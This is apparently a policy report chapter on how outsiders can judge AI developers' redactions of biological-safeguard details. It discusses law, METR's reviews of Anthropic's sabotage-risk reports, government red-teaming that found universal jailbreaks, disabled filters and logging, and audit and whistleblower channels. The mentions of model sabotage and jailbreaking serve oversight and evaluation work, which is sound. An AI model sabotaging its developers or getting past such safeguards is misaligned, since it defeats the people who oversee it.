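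The public figure was accurate when Corvane published it, and it is unclear whether leaving it online counts as making a misleading statement under state law. Repeating it in a blog post or interview in August would be much riskier. The company can protect itself by dating every figure and adding a note when one is out of date. The Code already requires the Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case would no longer hold. Corvane could publish a general version of that list so readers know what kind of event should make them doubt the card.

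Different definitions can also make two honest documents look inconsistent. The states' definition of catastrophic risk requires expert-level help and a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous property damage. The Code covers attacks and accidents, including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for an attacker, and sets no minimum number of victims. Corvane could truthfully tell the AI Office that its model poses a biological systemic risk and tell Californians that it poses no catastrophic risk. Anyone who saw both statements would suspect that one was false. Corvane would be safer assessing the risk under the wider European definition and explaining in the public version which part of that risk meets the states' definition.

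American national security law may conflict with the Code in a few places. The Code allows Corvane to redact classified details of a biological test from its Model Report. Corvane should leave such details out of its framework, which needs only a high-level description of its methods. In incident reports, however, the Code allows redactions only to comply with other EU law. If a serious incident involved classified American information, Corvane might have to choose between its promise to the AI Office and American law. This is unlikely, but the Code's text does not resolve it.

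Export controls are another, more ordinary source of possible conflict. American rules restrict sending abroad some technical information about producing listed pathogens and toxins, although they generally don't cover information that is already published. Five random answers from an open-ended test of a model without safeguards might include restricted material. It is unclear whether export controls count as "national security laws" that would excuse a redaction, and Kodama and Chen do not discuss this. Whether there is a conflict depends on what the answers contain, so Corvane should get legal advice before it files the samples.

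The state laws do not support a broader claim that American law lets a company keep biological details from the AI Office. The national security ground in SB 53 and the RAISE Act applies to documents that a developer publishes, so it gives Corvane no right to redact a confidential report to a foreign regulator.

Corvane can reduce the problem when it designs its tests. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which use stand-in questions to measure the same ability. Corvane could send samples from such a test to Brussels and keep the classified version in the United States. If it still has to remove something from the Model Report, it should mark the gap with the same kind of notice it uses in the public version, so that the AI Office knows what to ask about. The Code does not expressly require this.

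## How can an outsider tell whether a redaction is justified?

Suppose three companies each remove half a page from a system card and say they removed details of their biological filters to protect public safety. One removed a list of dangerous agents that its filter recognizes. Another removed its filter's training examples, which rivals would like to copy. The third removed test results showing that its filter misses most requests about toxins.

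Someone with only the public versions cannot tell these companies apart, because each developer decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish and can easily write the same justification. Even an honest redaction that meets the legal test can hide the fact that readers most need. The toxin results would help an attacker, so public safety justifies removing them, and the worse the filter performs, the stronger that justification becomes.

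An outsider needs to know whether publishing the redacted text would do harm, and whether reading it would change their view of the risk. Only someone who has seen the full text can answer these questions. State officials usually need an investigation to get it. The AI Office routinely receives it from signatories of the Code, but does not have to tell the public what it thinks of a company's summary. The other people who might be able to answer are reviewers whom the developer invites, government testers, auditors and the developer's own employees.

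### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The most detailed public record of outsiders judging redactions comes from METR's work on Anthropic's reports. That work began in August 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) gave the redacted text to METR and an internal team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

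METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions on four points: their scope, whether METR agreed with the stated reasons, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small, marked in the right places and justified on balance. Anthropic had removed details of how its newer models differed from older ones. METR had relied on those details and recommended summarizing them in the public version. Anthropic then added some details and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but did not publish the number.

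METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, covered five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It found that the redacted text did not greatly influence its conclusions. These corrections are modest, but someone who had read only the public version could not have made them.

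METR next reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which has ten redactions in its chapter on known chemical and biological weapons. METR examined only the section on automated research, which had no marked redactions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found a problem by comparing the public text with private evidence. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model met its threshold. Five had at first answered differently, and one of them never directly changed that answer when Anthropic followed up. METR called the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

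An inaccurate summary like this could appear in a biology chapter just as easily, and a reader looking for redactions would miss it. However, METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked expertise in those fields. No outsider appears to have published a judgment on the ten redactions.

METR's reviews also show that a check on redactions can miss information that was never in the report. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included that information in the report. Some answers resolved METR's objections, while others revealed flaws in Anthropic's experiments. The public learned of them only because METR described them.

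A reviewer who compares a full report with its public version also cannot find something the developer left out of both. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its February report had not considered the risk from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The biological filters had been off on those platforms for eleven months. A software setting had turned off the logging along with the filters, so the company's usual monitoring could not have revealed the gap. To find it, someone would have had to test the filters on those platforms or search the original conversations. thezvi found the August report mildly reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of what it knew.

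Anthropic also had one of its own models review the August report, with access to internal documents and messages. The model wrote that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, and could have published an abstract version instead. Anthropic printed the objection and called the model's criticisms fair. Anthropic's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, as the model itself pointed out, and the incident concerned alignment, not biology. But the exchange gave readers an opinion on how much the missing text mattered, which Anthropic's February notices did not.

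### When Anthropic must invite a reviewer

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The redactions must also be so significant that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the report's conclusions.

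Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger a review, so Anthropic could redact most of a chapter on a model it treats as able to help make known weapons, and the policy would not require it to show the full chapter to any outsider. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can demand a review of any risk report. It gained that power in April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), but had not used it for the August report.

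If a review takes place, the terms are good. Anthropic may withhold text from reviewers only to comply with legal prohibitions or to maintain its legal rights, not just because the text is sensitive or might leak. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of when the Board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must answer the same four questions about redactions that METR used, and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

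The policy's grounds for redacting the public version are broader than California's. They include contracts with third parties, confidential business information and personal privacy, and Anthropic does not treat the list as complete. The company promises to disclose every redaction but says only that it will "aim to" justify each one briefly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

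Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR see private material for the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk from AI agents inside those companies. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. METR says at the top of the report that it left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A similar statement above a biology chapter would be more informative than a dozen footnotes reading "public safety", provided that a biologist wrote it.

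### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is better equipped to judge biological safeguards. It employs specialists in chemical and biological misuse, can draw on the government's security agencies, and tries to break safeguards instead of only reading about them. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

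In September 2025, OpenAI described how the British institute had tested its safeguards against biological misuse. The company gave the testers private details of how the safeguards worked, versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and the ability to switch individual protections on and off. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities, some of which led to fixes. With this access, they could have distinguished the three companies at the start of this section within days.

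The public learns much less from this work. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two unnamed models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. This shows that a government can publish a measure of safeguard strength without helping an attacker. But without the models' names, a reader can't tell whether a particular company redacted a weakness.

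The institute also has no legal power to demand access. Developers cooperate voluntarily and can stop, so the institute has a reason to be discreet. It does not appear to have commented publicly on whether a developer's biological redactions were justified. Developers could invite such a comment under STREAM without any new law.

### Independent audits

An audit differs from a review by invitation if the law requires it and sets its terms. Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit each year from 2028. California's legislators considered annual audits for SB 53 but dropped them before the bill passed.

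An audit helps readers judge redactions only if it meets three conditions. First, the auditor must read the unredacted framework and the records behind it, since the public version may omit a measure that the company failed to carry out. Second, the auditor must assess the redactions themselves, because an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own procedures could approve an excessive redaction that complied with them. Third, the public must see the finding. If the developer can redact the published account of the audit on the same broad grounds as its framework, readers can't tell whether those redactions are justified either.

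Two California proposals concerned auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill focused on biology or redaction, but a register would at least help outsiders find out who had vouched for a company and whether anyone had complained about that auditor.

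The Associated Press reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it gives the public no right to see an audit or to know what the auditor read. It could still have some legal effect through the state laws. If a company announces that an external auditor has approved its biological safeguards when the auditor saw only the redacted version, an attorney general could call the announcement misleading.

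Some developers say they want binding rules. In a June 2026 policy paper, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, and continually disclose results and incidents.

### Employees who have read the full text

A developer's own staff are the only people certain to have seen both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out something important. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, one of them an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

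An employee who fears retaliation needs legal protection as well as a company policy. California's SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that the company punished them partly because of the report, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it.

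SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist who measured a filter's failure rate probably qualifies, but a communications manager who deleted that rate from the system card probably doesn't, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. This restriction makes sense for hazardous biology, because an employee can tell the Attorney General that a redaction is a pretext without making the removed text public.

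New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision of its own. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and the AI Office runs an anonymous online reporting channel. No public case in any of the three places appears to concern a redacted biological safeguard.

### Objections to outside review

A developer that picks its reviewers can pick friendly ones, or stop inviting those who criticize it. Similar conflicts of interest can have serious consequences in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. Anthropic's ban on financial interests and its rule that the Trust must approve reviewers address part of the problem, but the company still writes the rules and can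 change them.

METR's record suggests that invited reviewers can still be critical. It concluded that the evidence in the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim about automated research, although it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Anthropic published that report knowing that METR could criticize it. An auditor chosen by a regulator, or at random from an approved list, would be more independent, and a law such as Illinois's could provide for this.

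Confidentiality terms could also keep a reviewer's findings from the public. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and for its review of the February report it accepted that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing from the review. METR was also free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so a missing review would have been conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details. That would be enough for judging redactions, because a reviewer can write "the stated reason is wrong" or "this passage changes our conclusion" without revealing the passage.

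The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but not experience with biology, and METR has shown that an organization can have the testing experience without the biology. Developers also struggle to find enough specialists. MCNAIR, an outside group, used public evidence to assess Anthropic's September decision on novel weapons. It pointed out that the human tests behind the decision may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The few biologists qualified to check a company's redactions may be working for that company.

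Anthropic's policy lets it divide a report among reviewers by subject, so a biosecurity laboratory could read the biology chapter while METR reads the rest. Judging a redaction also takes less time than repeating a test. A virologist can decide in an afternoon whether a half-page list of agents would help an attacker. It is harder to judge whether the missing text undermines the company's conclusion, and a virologist may need an AI evaluator's help with that.

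Finally, each extra reader is another person who could leak hazardous text or have it stolen. This concern was one reason redaction failed in the H5N1 case. But two or three reviewers, unlike flu laboratories around the world, can read the unredacted page at the developer's office without taking a copy. They add little to the risk if 200 employees have already read it. A developer can also leave the most dangerous material, such as correct answers to questions about producing a pathogen, out of the report and let reviewers inspect it separately.

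### What a useful notice would tell a reader

Reviewers' findings help the public only if readers can easily connect them to the missing passage. State law requires a notice to describe a redaction's character and justification. Published proposals and METR's reviews suggest several additions that require little work from the developer and reveal nothing dangerous.

| What the notice should tell the reader | Where the idea comes from |
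|---|---|
| What kind of text is missing, and roughly how much | The model example from McCaslin and colleagues |
| Which single reason applies to this passage | METR's check of each label against the text behind it |
| What the developer can publish instead, such as a summary | METR's recommendation on the 2025 pilot report |
| Who outside the company has read the full text | STREAM's statement by an independent party, and METR's sample framework |
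| Whether the missing text changes the assessment of risk | The question on materiality in Anthropic's policy |

The last item matters most, and developers almost never provide it. It would separate the three companies at the start of this section even if all of them had good reasons to redact. The company that removed a list of agents could write:

> [We removed a half-page list of the agents that our filter recognizes (public safety). Two biologists from outside the company have read it. They agree that we should not publish it, and it does not change their view of the risk.]

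The company with the weak filter would need a different notice:

> [We removed half a page of filter results by subject (public safety). Two biologists from outside the company have read it. They agree that we should not publish it, but they consider the risk higher than our overall failure rate suggests.]

An attacker who reads the second notice learns that the filter is weaker on some subjects than on others, which is true of any filter, but doesn't learn which subjects. Customers and officials learn that they should ask questions. The company that removed its training examples would label the redaction as protecting trade secrets, and its reviewers could confirm that the label was accurate.

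A developer can also help people check the redaction years later by publishing the redacted document with a hash, a short code calculated from the full text. An investigator who obtains the full text can recalculate the hash to see whether the developer has changed the text since publication. The developer should add random characters to the text before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could test guesses at a short redacted passage until one matched.

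A dishonest company could invent a favourable review, but if its notice names the reviewers, a journalist can call them to check. An attorney general would also find it much easier to prove that a review never took place than to prove that a redaction was excessive.
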